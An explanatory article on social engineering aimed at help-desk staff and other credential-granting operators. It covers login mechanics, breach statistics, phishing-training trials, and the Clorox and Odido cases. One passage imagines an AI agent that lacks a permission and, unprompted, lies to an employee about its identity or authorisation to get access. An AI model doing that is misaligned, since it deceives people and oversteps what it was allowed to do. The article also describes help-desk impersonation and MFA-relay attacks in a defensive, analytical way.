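# Human operators as the attack surface when AI agents seek credentials

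## Credentials and the people who can grant them

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of the right to enter, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token stored in a browser. People forget passwords, lose phones and lock themselves out, so organisations authorise some staff to issue new credentials, restore lost ones or approve access that the software would otherwise refuse. These staff are operators, and they include help-desk workers, engineers on call for emergencies and the custodians of cryptographic keys.

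A system's attack surface is the full set of points where an attacker can try to get in, and it includes the system's human operators. An attacker who finds no flaw in the software can still try social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person to get access. Criminals have done this for decades, but AI agents are newer. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or a terminal. If it runs into a locked system halfway through a task, it may turn to a person who can unlock it.

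### One login, from password to session token

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out how each step should work when, for example, an employee logs in to the company's email. The guidelines come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose standards many private firms also follow.

The employee first types a password. A well-run server stores the result of a one-way calculation on the password rather than the password itself, repeats that calculation on whatever the employee types, and compares the two. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires at least 15 characters for a password that works alone and at least eight for one used with a second proof of identity. The server must also disable the password after no more than 100 wrong attempts in a row. These measures make guessing hard, but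 they don't constrain someone who can replace the password. In Microsoft Entra ID, the service that handles logins for Microsoft 365, a Helpdesk Administrator can change passwords, and a Global Administrator can reset anyone's, including those of other administrators.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two of three kinds of proof at login: something the user knows, something the user has and something the user is. The second proof usually involves a phone. An app on the phone may compute a one-time code from a stored secret and the current time, which the server checks by doing the same calculation. The server may instead send a code by text message, or a notification that asks the user to approve the login. NIST no longer accepts a tap on "approve" alone and requires the user to transfer a number from one device to the other.

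Nothing ties a code that a user types to the login in progress, so an employee can enter it on a fake page and the page's operator can pass it on to the real site. Phishing-resistant authentication prevents this by tying the proof to the genuine site. Under FIDO2 and WebAuthn, the standards behind hardware security keys and passkeys, the device picks which secret to use according to the web domain that the connection has authenticated. A look-alike site has a different domain, so the device has no secret to offer it, even if the page has fooled the employee. The smart cards that US government staff carry go further by signing their answer together with data unique to that encrypted connection, which protects the user even when the impostor has obtained a certificate in the real site's name. NIST's *Glossary* defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without reliance on the vigilance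 of the claimant", meaning the person trying to log in.

When an employee loses their security key, protection again depends on human vigilance, because somebody has to let the employee in without the key. In Microsoft's system, an Authentication Administrator can change the login methods of some users, and a Privileged Authentication Administrator can change those of all users. Either can also create a Temporary Access Pass, a passcode that by default lasts one hour and can be used more than once in that time. An organisation can extend the lifetime to 30 days.

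The University of Illinois' *How to Create a Temporary Access Pass (TAP) in Microsoft Entra ID* describes a routine, legitimate use of such a pass. A user with no working login method writes to the help desk, which verifies the user's identity over Zoom. The user then receives a passcode that works without the password or the strong second factor. A large university needs a service like this, but during the meeting the account's security depends on one person's judgement over video, even if hardware normally protects the account. NIST permits recovery through a provider's own staff if the provider bases the method on a documented risk analysis.

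Once the employee has passed both checks, the server issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in from one click to the next. It works for whoever holds it, so a thief who has the token needs neither the password nor the phone. The token is normally a browser cookie, and NIST's *Session Management* requires it to be random, at least 64 bits long and subject to a time limit. Some newer designs make a copied token useless elsewhere by requiring the browser to prove that it holds a secret key, but these designs are still spreading. A related kind of token, the access token, lets an application act for the user. NIST warns that access tokens, and the refresh tokens that renew them, may stay valid long after the user has left.

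People also affect this last stage. An administrator can shut an intruder out by cancelling refresh tokens. A user or administrator who agrees to connect an outside application to the company's data causes the system to issue that application a token. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response company, describes a campaign in the first half of 2025 in which a group labelled UNC6040 telephoned staff and got them to hand over credentials and authorise an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate business application. The staff did not have to be administrators, but they did need the right to authorise an application.

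### What each kind of operator can grant

Help-desk staff restore access to accounts one at a time. Depending on their role, they can reset a password, register a new phone in place of a lost one, or issue a temporary pass. The account may belong to someone with far greater powers than the person who reset it. This is why Mandiant singles out a second group, UNC3944, which overlaps with the group the press calls Scattered Spider. Its members posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change MFA settings.

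On-call engineers take turns being available day and night to repair systems that fail. Unlike help desk staff, who work on accounts, they work on servers, databases, network settings and often the stores where programs keep their own passwords. Many can raise their own permissions for the length of an incident or approve a colleague's request to do so. Some can use emergency access, which is set up in advance to bypass normal approval during an outage. They have these powers because waiting for approval in the middle of the night can do more harm than an occasional mistake, but they tend to use them when they have the least time to think.

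A key custodian is a person entrusted with a cryptographic key or a share of one. The key may sign security certificates, release funds or unlock encrypted backups. Other computers accept its signature regardless of how it was obtained, so a custodian's mistaken approval affects everyone who trusts the key. Organisations therefore often split important keys and require several custodians to agree.

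Software maintainers with release rights hold a similar power, usually with less formality. A maintainer looks after a program or a library (code that other programs build on) and can publish new versions, which other people's computers may download and run automatically. Often a single token is enough to publish. Mandiant investigated one theft in which malicious code, spread through the JavaScript package service NPM, searched infected machines for tokens to NPM and to GitHub, the largest host of shared code. A volunteer who holds such a token may not realize that it can give access to other people's systems.

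### Who is asking

Voice phishing, or vishing, is social engineering over the telephone. Mandiant distinguishes it from email phishing because a live person can adapt the conversation to the target's answers, and because automated filters, which stop much fraudulent email, do little against calls.

The term "phishing-resistant" causes some confusion. NIST uses "phishing" to mean luring a user to a counterfeit site or service, and phishing-resistant authentication defends only against that. A caller who persuades a help desk to register a new phone uses no counterfeit site and bypasses the security key. So a firm can give every employee phishing-resistant logins and remain open to voice phishing, as long as its staff can replace those logins based on a conversation alone.

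The requester may be a human attacker working without AI. This is the oldest case and has by far the longest record, in both court files and incident reports. These attacks are limited by the labour they require. Jurgen Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, told CyberScoop (*The phone call is the new phishing email*, 2026) that impersonation calls take time and skill, so attackers make them only when they expect a large return.

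A human attacker may also use AI to research a target, write messages or imitate a voice. *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* (McWalters, 2026), a somewhat promotional Google Cloud article, describes attackers who clone executives' voices from recorded speeches and earnings calls. If AI makes persuasive calls easy to produce, the limit that Kutscher describes loosens, and people who weren't worth an afternoon's effort to deceive become worth targeting. The human still chooses the victim and intends the deception, even when an agent carries out the whole attack.

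The case is different when an agent working on a user's legitimate request lacks a permission and turns, on its own initiative, to an employee who can grant it. A good assistant would ask openly. The problem arises if the agent misstates who it is, why it wants the access or who has agreed to it, when nobody told it to deceive anyone. With no criminal to arrest, the remedies lie with the company that trained the model and the organisation that deployed it. The evidence comes mostly from experiments and developers' own incident reports. Confusing this with AI-assisted crime makes both harder to judge, because a rise in cloned-voice fraud does not show whether agents deceive unprompted, and an agent's lie in a test is only weak evidence of what criminals are doing.

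But the decision can look the same to the operator in every case. A plausible message or call comes in, saying that someone needs access.

### How often attackers get in through people

The best-known figures on how intruders first get in come from Mandiant's investigations of 2025 intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits, or attacks on software flaws, were the most common route at 32%, voice phishing was second at 11%, and email phishing had fallen to 6%. Mandiant's full report adds the other routes and a separate count for cloud compromises, in which the intruder reached data or services that the victim kept with an online provider.

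| Route of first entry, 2025 | All investigations with a known route | Cloud compromises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit of a software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Foothold left by another intruder | 10% | not listed |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Compromised or malicious website | 8% | not listed |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% |
| Compromise of a third party | 5% | 17% |
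| Other | 13% | 9% |

Across all investigations, flaws in software let in about twice as many intruders as the two kinds of phishing combined. In the cloud, however, voice phishing is the most common route, probably because the provider maintains the software, which leaves the customer's logins and the people who manage them as the easier way in. But a few active groups can change a figure like this substantially, and SecurityWeek, a trade publication, attributed the cloud result largely to ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. Across regions, voice phishing ranked second in the Americas, with 14%, but was not among the top three in the Europe, Middle East and Africa region or the Asia-Pacific region.

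The sample consists of targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated between January 1 and December 31, 2025, and for which its staff could tell how the intruder got in. CyberScoop and McWalters both omit this qualification and describe the figures as shares of "all" incidents. An organisation enters the sample only if somebody noticed the break-in and called Mandiant, so the sample probably overrepresents large firms and serious damage and includes few small businesses, individuals or volunteer software projects.

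These figures are also shares of successful break-ins, so they don't measure how often deception works. They leave out failed attempts, such as a call to a help-desk worker who refused to reset a password. The 11% for voice phishing covers calls to ordinary employees as well as help desks, so it doesn't measure how often operators in particular gave way. Some deceptions may be counted in other rows, because a password recorded as "stolen" may have come from an earlier trick that nobody traced.

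Email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and then 6%. Part of the last drop could be relabelling, because Mandiant has redrawn its categories to separate live conversation from email lures.

The table does not record whether attackers used AI. It counts a caller with a cloned voice in the same row as a caller who is good at imitating accents. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, but that is its investigators' overall judgement and cannot be derived from these shares. An AI agent that asked an employee for access as part of its assigned work would not have a separate row either.

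## Why staff comply with false requests, and what training changes

Most research on false requests at work uses simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its own staff fake phishing emails and records who clicks. A few researchers have telephoned employees or walked into their offices. Nearly all of these tests involved staff in general rather than help-desk workers, on-call engineers or key custodians, so claims about how much operators differ from their colleagues are mostly inference.

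### Pressures on the person who receives the request

In *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks*, Bullée (2018) identified the persuasion principle used at each step of 74 attack scenarios from four books by social engineers. Authority came up considerably more often than any other. But the books describe successful attacks, so they can't show whether the targets would have complied without it. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested this in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, in which 31 people visited the offices of 118 employees and asked for their office keys. Half of the visitors claimed authority, but this made no significant difference to whether employees complied. Receiving a security message beforehand did make a significant difference, with 37% of the employees who had received it handing over their keys, against 62.5% of those who hadn't. A sample of 118 could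 miss a modest effect of authority, but most of the employees who hadn't received the message gave up their keys whether or not the visitor claimed authority.

Urgency is harder to measure, because researchers usually build it into their test emails without varying it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three emails to each of 4,554 employees of a Swiss company over several weeks in 2021. The emails used common phishing elements such as urgency and a threatened consequence for doing nothing. About a quarter of the employees submitted login details, real or invented, at least once. No group received a calm version of the same email, so the results don't show how much urgency contributed. Employees gave lack of time as a reason for not finishing the training that followed.

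*Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence on workload, from hospital networks in the eastern United States. A security company sent staff fake phishing emails, and about six weeks later the researchers surveyed people who had clicked and people who had not. In the 397 responses analysed, workload was the only factor with a significant link to clicking. The link was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.16 (0 means no relation), and the whole model explained only 4.4% of the variation in who clicked. Workload here means how rushed and pressured people said they were. The number of emails they received per day made no significant difference. Only about one in eight of the people surveyed gave usable answers, and having clicked on a bad link may make someone more likely to describe the job as hectic.

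The same survey found no significant relation between clicking and an employee's stated intention to follow security policy. This is partly because almost all employees said they intended to follow it. Their average answer was 6.7 out of 7, which left little variation to compare with clicking. Either way, employers can't identify who will click by asking staff whether they intend to be careful.

Some employees click on test after test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 test emails that a large university sent to 19,341 staff in 17 rounds between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. The first click may have made the second more likely, for instance if people learned that clicking did them no harm. Or the people who clicked may have been more prone to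 it all along, because of their technical skills or the demands of their jobs. After adjusting for such lasting differences, the paper estimates that the first click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. It concludes that lasting differences between employees explain most repeat clicking, but the upper estimate fits that conclusion poorly because it is about two-thirds of the raw 11-point gap.

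*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) provides the closest evidence on staff whose job is to help people. The study divided 14,733 employees of a large company by how they used computers. Staff who served the public and mostly used one program, such as shop workers, clicked significantly more than office staff who worked on computers all day, and also more than field staff who seldom used one. The public-facing staff reported 7.6% of the test emails, against 22% for the office staff. Lain and colleagues suggest that what a job expects of people may matter as well as their technical skill, but the data can't separate the two, and the trial didn't measure helpfulness directly. Pressure to be helpful could still plausibly affect help desk staff, because a worker who treats every caller as a suspect is doing the job badly.

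### Field trials of training

Employers mostly respond to these weaknesses with training. The usual method is embedded training, in which an employee who falls for a test email lands on a page that explains the mistake.

Lain and colleagues tested this method on the same 14,733 employees from July 2019 to October 2020. Each employee received eight test emails. A random half saw a training page whenever they took the dangerous step, such as entering a password. The half assigned to training clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of emails), compared with 3,087 times (about 5.2%) for the other half. They also took the dangerous step more often, 2,730 times compared with 2,155.

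A follow-up questionnaire suggested that the training gave some employees a false sense of security. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page meant a filter had caught a real attack. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since only 151 of the 1,000 employees sent the questionnaire completed it. The training was also voluntary, so the trial didn't test the effect of requiring people to read the page.

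The same trial also tested a warning banner on top of the suspicious email, a simpler measure than training. Employees who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times in an equally large group that saw a short banner and 1,289 times in another that saw a detailed one. The company put these banners only on its own test emails, so some staff may have learned that a banner meant a test. Even so, the difference is far larger than any the training produced.

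The trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, found that training helped, but only slightly. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed 19,789 employees through eight monthly test emails in 2023. One randomly chosen group saw only an error page after clicking. Four others saw training, either general or specific to the email, as a static page or an interactive exercise. Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, a relative reduction estimated at 9.5% in a statistical model. The choice of email mattered much more, as average click rates ranged from 1.8% for one email to 30.8% for another. Employees also had to take an annual security course, but those who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

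Ho and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to how little attention people paid. Depending on the format, employees closed between 37% and 51% of the training pages immediately, and they completed only 24% of sessions. People who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later tests. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues see some support for the first explanation, because people who completed the static version did no better afterwards. But the interactive version required people to answer every question, and fewer people finished it, so it may have selected a more careful group.

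The later Swiss trial tried to separate the effect of training content from the effect of a reminder. Some employees who fell for a test email were sent to training. Others received only a notice, copied to their manager, that another failure would mean mandatory training. A control group never learned that it had failed. Among people who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of the group with training alone and 1.5% of the group with the notice alone. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder and that the content adds nothing. The conclusion is reasonable, but those percentages represent only ten people, one person and two people, respectively, and a notice copied to a manager is a threat as well as a reminder. Promising a box of chocolates as a reward for reporting had no observable benefit.

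*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training, which might avoid the problem of staff not reading the page. About 12,000 employees at a US financial technology firm took a course with a quiz, and half of them also did interactive exercises. When each employee was then sent one test email, 10.5% of the trained and 9.8% of the untrained clicked, a difference well within chance. However, the untrained group had only 462 members, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at San Diego.

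Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training and found a similar gap between what people learn and what they do. Training improved predictors of behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes, by about one standard deviation. Its estimated effect on behaviour itself was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero or quite large.

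Better training pages might still help. In the university data, Hydari and colleagues found that repeat clicking largely disappeared after pages that dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report. Pages that marked up the clues in the email were associated with slightly more repeat clicking. But each page was paired with a single test email, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the email's. A randomised trial that varied only the page would isolate its effect.

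### Whether training speeds up reporting

The older argument for training is that click rates fall over time. In *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, Gordon, Wright and colleagues (2019) examined more than 2.9 million test emails at six institutions and found that employees were less likely to click after repeated campaigns. Ho and colleagues object that without an untrained group, such before-and-after comparisons can't show whether staff improved or the later emails were easier to spot.

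A stronger argument is that an organisation needs only one person to recognise a phishing email and report it quickly, so that the security team can remove the other copies. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on a test email arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and in the last five months their reports uncovered 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns.

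A fast report can still come after someone has clicked. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 test emails at the financial firm, and the report came first for nine of them. In those nine cases, the security team typically had about half an hour before anyone clicked.

Reporting is valuable, but these trials give little reason to credit training for it. In the same trial, 9.7% of trained employees and 8.9% of untrained ones reported their email, again a difference within chance. The Swiss company got its reports by giving staff an easy button and assigning people and software to act on what came in. Staff who heard back that they had been right went on to report more. Employees still need to know that the button exists and what it is for, and telling them is a good use of a short training session.

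Simulated attacks can also do harm that click rates don't measure. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* warns that secret tests can damage morale and trust, and that staff who fear being caught out may start to ignore genuine official messages.

### One hundred requests

Suppose each employee complies with a false request 1% of the time, which is much lower than most of the click rates above. If an attacker asks 100 people and each decides independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one complies is about 63%. For n people who each comply with probability p, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

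| Each person's failure rate | 10 people asked | 100 people asked | 500 people asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.905% (1% less the relative reduction at San Diego) | 8.7% | 60% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Training as effective as San Diego's would lower the chance of at least one failure among 100 people from 63% to 60%. To lower it to 5%, each person would have to fail only about once in 2,000 requests, and no training trial has come close to that rate.

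Adding a second check reduces the risk more easily than making staff more vigilant. If staff wrongly accept 1% of false requests and a second check misses 1% for unrelated reasons, only 0.01% of false requests succeed. Over 100 such requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. The second check has to be separate, though. A colleague who glances at the same convincing message will tend to make the same mistake, whereas calling back a number already on file doesn't depend on how convincing the message was.

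The 63% figure is not a forecast, because it assumes that employees decide independently, and they don't. Suppose that during a major outage, which affects one day in ten, every employee has a 10% chance of complying, and on other days nobody complies. The average compliance rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks a day at random and asks 100 people has only about a 10% chance of at least one success. During an outage, at least one success is almost certain, and about ten people comply. Decisions also stop being independent when one employee warns the others, which helps the defender, or when the attacker learns from each refusal, which helps the attacker.

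Differences between employees also affect an attacker's chances. If one person in 100 always complies and the other 99 never do, the average compliance rate is 1%, but an attacker who asks all 100 is certain to succeed. Asking the same person repeatedly is less effective than asking different people, because someone who has refused once is probably one of the more careful employees. The first Swiss trial shows this effect. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the test emails, and if every click had been an independent event with that probability, about 37% of employees would have clicked at least once in eight emails, but 32% did. Repeated attempts can still reach most employees, even when some are more careful than others. At San Diego, the share who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth.

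### From an email click to a live call

Click rates can't be used to estimate the chance that a help desk will reset a password for an impostor. A click is often only the first step. In the first Swiss trial, about 73% of clicks led to the dangerous action, while at San Diego a click alone counted as a failure. Such a reset gives the attacker the password without any further step.

An employee can leave an email unanswered for an hour or show it to a colleague, but Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson argue that a live conversation makes people feel they must respond quickly, without that time to think. However, a help desk can require proof of identity before it does anything, while an ordinary employee reading an email seldom has such a rule to follow.

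The closest experimental evidence on live calls comes from a small study, *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, in which Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four callers phone 48 employees and ask them to download and run software from an untrusted website. Of the employees without prior training, 46% did so, compared with 9% of those trained a week earlier and 55% of those trained two weeks earlier. These percentages fit groups of 26, 11 and 11 people, so the apparent loss of the training effect reflects one person complying in one group of 11 and six in the other. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) gives 40% for the phone test, which matches the combined rate for the three groups.

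In *Psychological manipulation*, an article for the security research centre CREST, Bullée concludes from this research that a single round of training isn't enough and that repeating the same message doesn't work either. The first lesson probably applies to help desks, because the effects of training are weak and short-lived in other settings. The finding on workload may also apply, since a worker with a queue of callers has a reason to hurry each one, but these studies didn't measure that.

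Reporting helps less against phone calls than against mass email. One report of a mass email lets the security team delete the identical copies in other inboxes. A phone call reaches one person, and if the caller persuades them, there may be nobody else to report it. A worker who refuses a suspicious caller can still warn the next shift, provided the organisation has a way to pass the warning on before the caller tries again.

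## Help desks and account recovery

Account recovery restores people's access after they lose a password or a device. Large organisations do this every day, usually through a help desk, and nearly everyone who asks is genuine. But recovery also lets one worker, after one phone call, replace the passwords, codes and security keys that protect an account.

### From a request to a new login

An employee phones or writes to the help desk to say that they can't log in. The worker checks that the request comes from that employee by following the organisation's procedure, which may involve comparing a face on video with a staff photo, asking for an employee number or directing the person to a self-service tool. If the check succeeds, the worker changes the records that the login server uses, for example by setting a new password or removing a lost phone from the account so that the employee can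 register another.

Once a help desk worker registers a new phone for an account, the server treats it the same as the old one. The server has no information about how sure the worker was of the caller's identity, so a phone added after a careless call gives access to the same email, files and administrative tools as one the employee registered in person. Many companies also use single sign-on, in which one login opens many applications, so a single reset can give access to all of them.

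A new phone registered on an account works until somebody removes it, so it also lasts longer than many stolen credentials, such as session tokens, which expire. The criminal group Scattered Spider registers its own MFA devices on accounts it has taken over to keep its access, according to *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They updated it in July 2025 with agencies in Canada, Australia and the UK.

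Recovery tends to be weaker than the login it restores because the help desk can't ask for the thing the employee has lost and has to accept a substitute. The substitute could be just as strong, such as a spare security key registered in advance, but often it is a conversation. An attacker can choose which route to try, so the account is only as safe as the easier one. Suppose that one impostor in a million gets past a security key login, and one in 100 gets past the help desk. An attacker who calls the help desk then has a one in 100 chance of getting in, however strong the security key is.

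Mobile carriers also handle a form of account recovery when a customer loses a phone and asks to move the number to a new SIM card. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider has persuaded carriers to move targets' numbers to SIM cards in the group's possession, which gave it access to the targets' MFA prompts. A company that sends login codes by text message therefore depends on identity checks it doesn't control, at every carrier its staff use.

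### Why facts about a person prove little

Many help desks check identity by asking for facts, such as a date of birth, an employee number or a manager's name. A password works as proof because few people know it and its owner can change it, but most personal facts have neither property. The whole department knows a manager's name, which often also appears on a professional networking site. Banks, schools and doctors keep a person's date of birth on file, and it never changes. Answering such a question correctly also reveals the fact to whoever asked.

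According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider collects personal details from social media, other open sources, commercial intelligence tools and leaked databases, and commonly looks for users with elevated access. The group often makes several calls to a help desk, some of them only to gather information. A help desk worker may therefore reveal something that makes a later caller more convincing, even without resetting any credentials.

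Each large breach adds to the facts an impostor can give a help desk. In February 2026, criminals stole customer records from Odido, a Dutch phone company. Have I Been Pwned's *Odido Data Breach*, an entry in a public register of leaks, lists dates of birth, addresses, bank account numbers, identity document numbers and customer service notes among the exposed data. CPO Magazine reported that the leak also included a code word that Odido's representatives ask customers for. Odido replied that the code word gives no access to accounts, services or personal data. That may be true of its login systems, but representatives can no longer safely rely on the code word to check who is calling.

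In *Odido added to Checkyourhack*, the Dutch police warned customers that the combination of stolen data lets a criminal pose convincingly as an Odido employee. So a criminal can use the same data to impersonate either a customer or the company.

Asking callers more questions helps less than one might expect because the answers leak together. If impostors had an independent 10% chance of knowing each of four answers, only one in 10,000 would know all four. But if one in ten holds a stolen file with all four answers, one in ten passes, and asking the last three questions doesn't stop anyone who has the file. Questions do stop callers who have done no research, so they are still worth asking, but correct answers are not proof of identity.

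### Two directions of impersonation

The FBI and CISA describe impostors who pose as employees and persuade the help desk to reset a password or move the employee's MFA to a device the impostor controls. The agencies also describe impostors who pose as the help desk or IT department and persuade employees to give up a password or one-time code, or to run software that gives the impostor remote access.

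An impostor who poses as an employee needs to deceive only one help desk worker, who may be able to open almost any account in the company. But the help desk has fairly few workers, so the organisation can give all of them a strict procedure and software that enforces it. An impostor who poses as the help desk can try any employee. Each employee can usually give away only their own access, but few have a procedure for checking that a call from IT is genuine. They are used to doing what IT asks, and a help desk that phones them about real problems reinforces the habit.

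Phishing-resistant authentication helps only against impostors who pose as the desk and send employees to a counterfeit page.

The July 2025 update added the agencies' description of callers who pose as employees, but Clorox, the US maker of bleach and household goods, says its own help desk received such calls in August 2023. The advisory is therefore a better record of what investigators were ready to publish than of how the group's methods developed. It draws on FBI investigations up to June 2025 and on public reporting, and it does not indicate which of the two approaches is more common.

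Both approaches make the intruder look like a member of staff to colleagues, with a familiar name and a working company login. The FBI and CISA say that Scattered Spider often searches a victim's email and chat for signs that anyone has noticed the break-in, and that its members frequently join the calls where the security team plans its response.

### Clorox and its help-desk contractor

Few organisations publish what was said in the call that let an intruder in. Clorox has made some of it public because it is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk from 2013 until the attack. The account below is Clorox's, and no court has yet tested it. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the complaint contains three partial transcripts, which omit what was said before and after the extracts.

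Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a caller posing as an employee persuaded Cognizant's agents to reset passwords and MFA. The agents had the authority to reset both, so they could remove every barrier on an account. Clorox says they should have sent the caller to a self-service reset tool called MyID. The Record reports that if the tool was unavailable, they should have asked for a manager's name and the account's username. CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures* lists a MyID number instead of the username. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) adds that the procedure included confirmation emails.

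Clorox says the help desk agents made none of the identity checks. According to court documents quoted by The Record, an agent reset two passwords "without any further questioning or identity verification". The agent then reset the caller's MFA. Clorox argues that this last request should have raised suspicion because the caller had by then reported losing every means of access. People do sometimes lose everything at once, for instance when a bag is stolen, but a mistake does the most damage when the request is to replace all of an account's protections.

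Accounts of the pleadings differ on how often the caller phoned. CPO Magazine reports three calls over two days, while Information Age reports that the caller called back four times in one day, had a phone number changed and later obtained resets on a second employee's account. Either way, several resets in quick succession were a warning sign that the desk could have recognized without having to judge a voice.

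The help desk agents allegedly skipped the procedure, so the impostor did not have to defeat it. CPO Magazine connects the attack with Scattered Spider, a group known for researching its targets, but remarks that the transcripts make such expertise look unnecessary. The fallback procedure only tested whether the caller knew a manager's name and an account detail, so even an agent who followed it would have had weak evidence of who was calling.

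Clorox is asking for $380 million, of which $49 million is for direct remediation. The company had to stop shipping some products for an extended period, and they disappeared from shops. Clorox attributes part of the damage to Cognizant's response after the resets. It says it detected the intruder within three hours of the ransomware being deployed, and that Cognizant then delayed shutting off affected accounts, failed to restore databases that another contractor later recovered, and sent staff without the necessary skills. The $380 million is Clorox's estimate for the whole failure, including the allegedly bad response, so it can't be used as the cost of one mistaken reset.

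Cognizant rejects the blame. It told reporters that "Clorox hired Cognizant for a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it had reasonably performed them. In a longer statement quoted by Cyber Daily, it said it was shocking that a company of Clorox's size had such an "inept" internal security system.

The argument about scope depends on whether checking identity was part of Cognizant's job. Clorox says it was, and points to weekly meetings between the companies and to Cognizant's own notes, which marked agents as "educated" on the new procedure in February 2023. If those notes are genuine, Cognizant will find it hard to argue that verification was someone else's responsibility. The notes may also support the negligence claim, since agents who had learned the rule had less excuse for ignoring it.

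Cognizant's criticism of Clorox's own security bears more on the size of the damages than on who was at fault. A reset gives an impostor the access of one employee. The shutdown of production and shipping also depended partly on what that employee's account could reach and how quickly anyone noticed the intrusion, and Clorox was responsible for at least some of that. A client that lets one help desk agent replace every protection on an account also accepts the risk that one mistake may give an attacker access.

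The case is still open. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reported on March 25 that a California judge had dismissed the intentional misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit proceed. The complaint also alleged breach of contract, breach of good faith and gross negligence. Such a ruling at this stage normally means that the remaining claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true, and leaves the facts to be decided later.

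### The call to Odido

At Odido, the impostor posed as the IT department and called a customer service employee. The caller wanted that employee's own login rather than a reset for someone else. This differs from the Clorox case, although *Police believe Dutch gang was behind Odido mass data hack* (Darroch, 2026) describes the call as one to the company's help desk.

The Dutch police reconstructed the call from a recording. According to their account in rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Nederland* (2026), a Dutch-speaking man claimed to be a colleague from IT and convinced the employee by using internal terminology. The employee entered a username, password and verification code on a fake Odido login page, which gave the criminals access to the company's internal systems. The police later published part of the recording and asked the public to identify the voice, so they evidently believe it is the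 caller's real voice.

The employee had no reliable way to confirm that the caller worked in IT, and nothing tied the verification code to Odido's real site. MFA was in place, but the employee could pass on both factors in the same conversation.

Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026) reports that an earlier call from a supposed IT worker had made Odido suspicious, and that the company alerted staff to a possible scam. The criminals succeeded with another call the next day. Sharing a warning ought to help most in a situation like this, because the threat was specific and recent. One case can't show how often such warnings work, and others may have refused calls that nobody reported. But people who receive a warning still have to recognise the scam caller themselves, and at least one person at Odido did not.

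NL Times' *Odido only noticed theft of 6.2 million people's data* (2026) reported that Odido blocked the compromised account within an hour, according to its chief executive, Tisha van Lammeren. By then the intruders had downloaded the data of millions of customers without setting off an alarm. Odido and an outside security firm examined the traces that day and concluded that the intruders had taken nothing. They learned otherwise two days later, when the hackers got in touch. The damage depended on the employee's mistake, but also on a customer service account that could reach millions of records and the lack of an effective alarm for bulk copying.

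ShinyHunters, the group that claimed the attack, demanded €1 million and published the data when Odido refused to pay. The attack affected about 6.2 million people. Odido learned only in early March, from the published files, that those affected included business customers. By May, two Dutch regulators were investigating the company's security and how long it had kept customer data, and a privacy foundation had filed a class action, according to Techzine's *Hackers tipped off Dutch telco Odido about its own data breach*.

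Earlier accounts differ from the police version. Techzine's *Major hack of Dutch telco Odido was a classic case* reports that unnamed sources told the Dutch broadcaster NOS in February that the criminals had first phished several employees' passwords and then phoned the employees to get past MFA. Total Telecom added that the employees may have worked for external call centres abroad. The police account deserves more weight because investigators have a recording, though a recording of one call doesn't rule out others. The dates also conflict. Van Lammeren said the attackers took the data on February 5, but Hart van Nederland dated the successful call to February 6.

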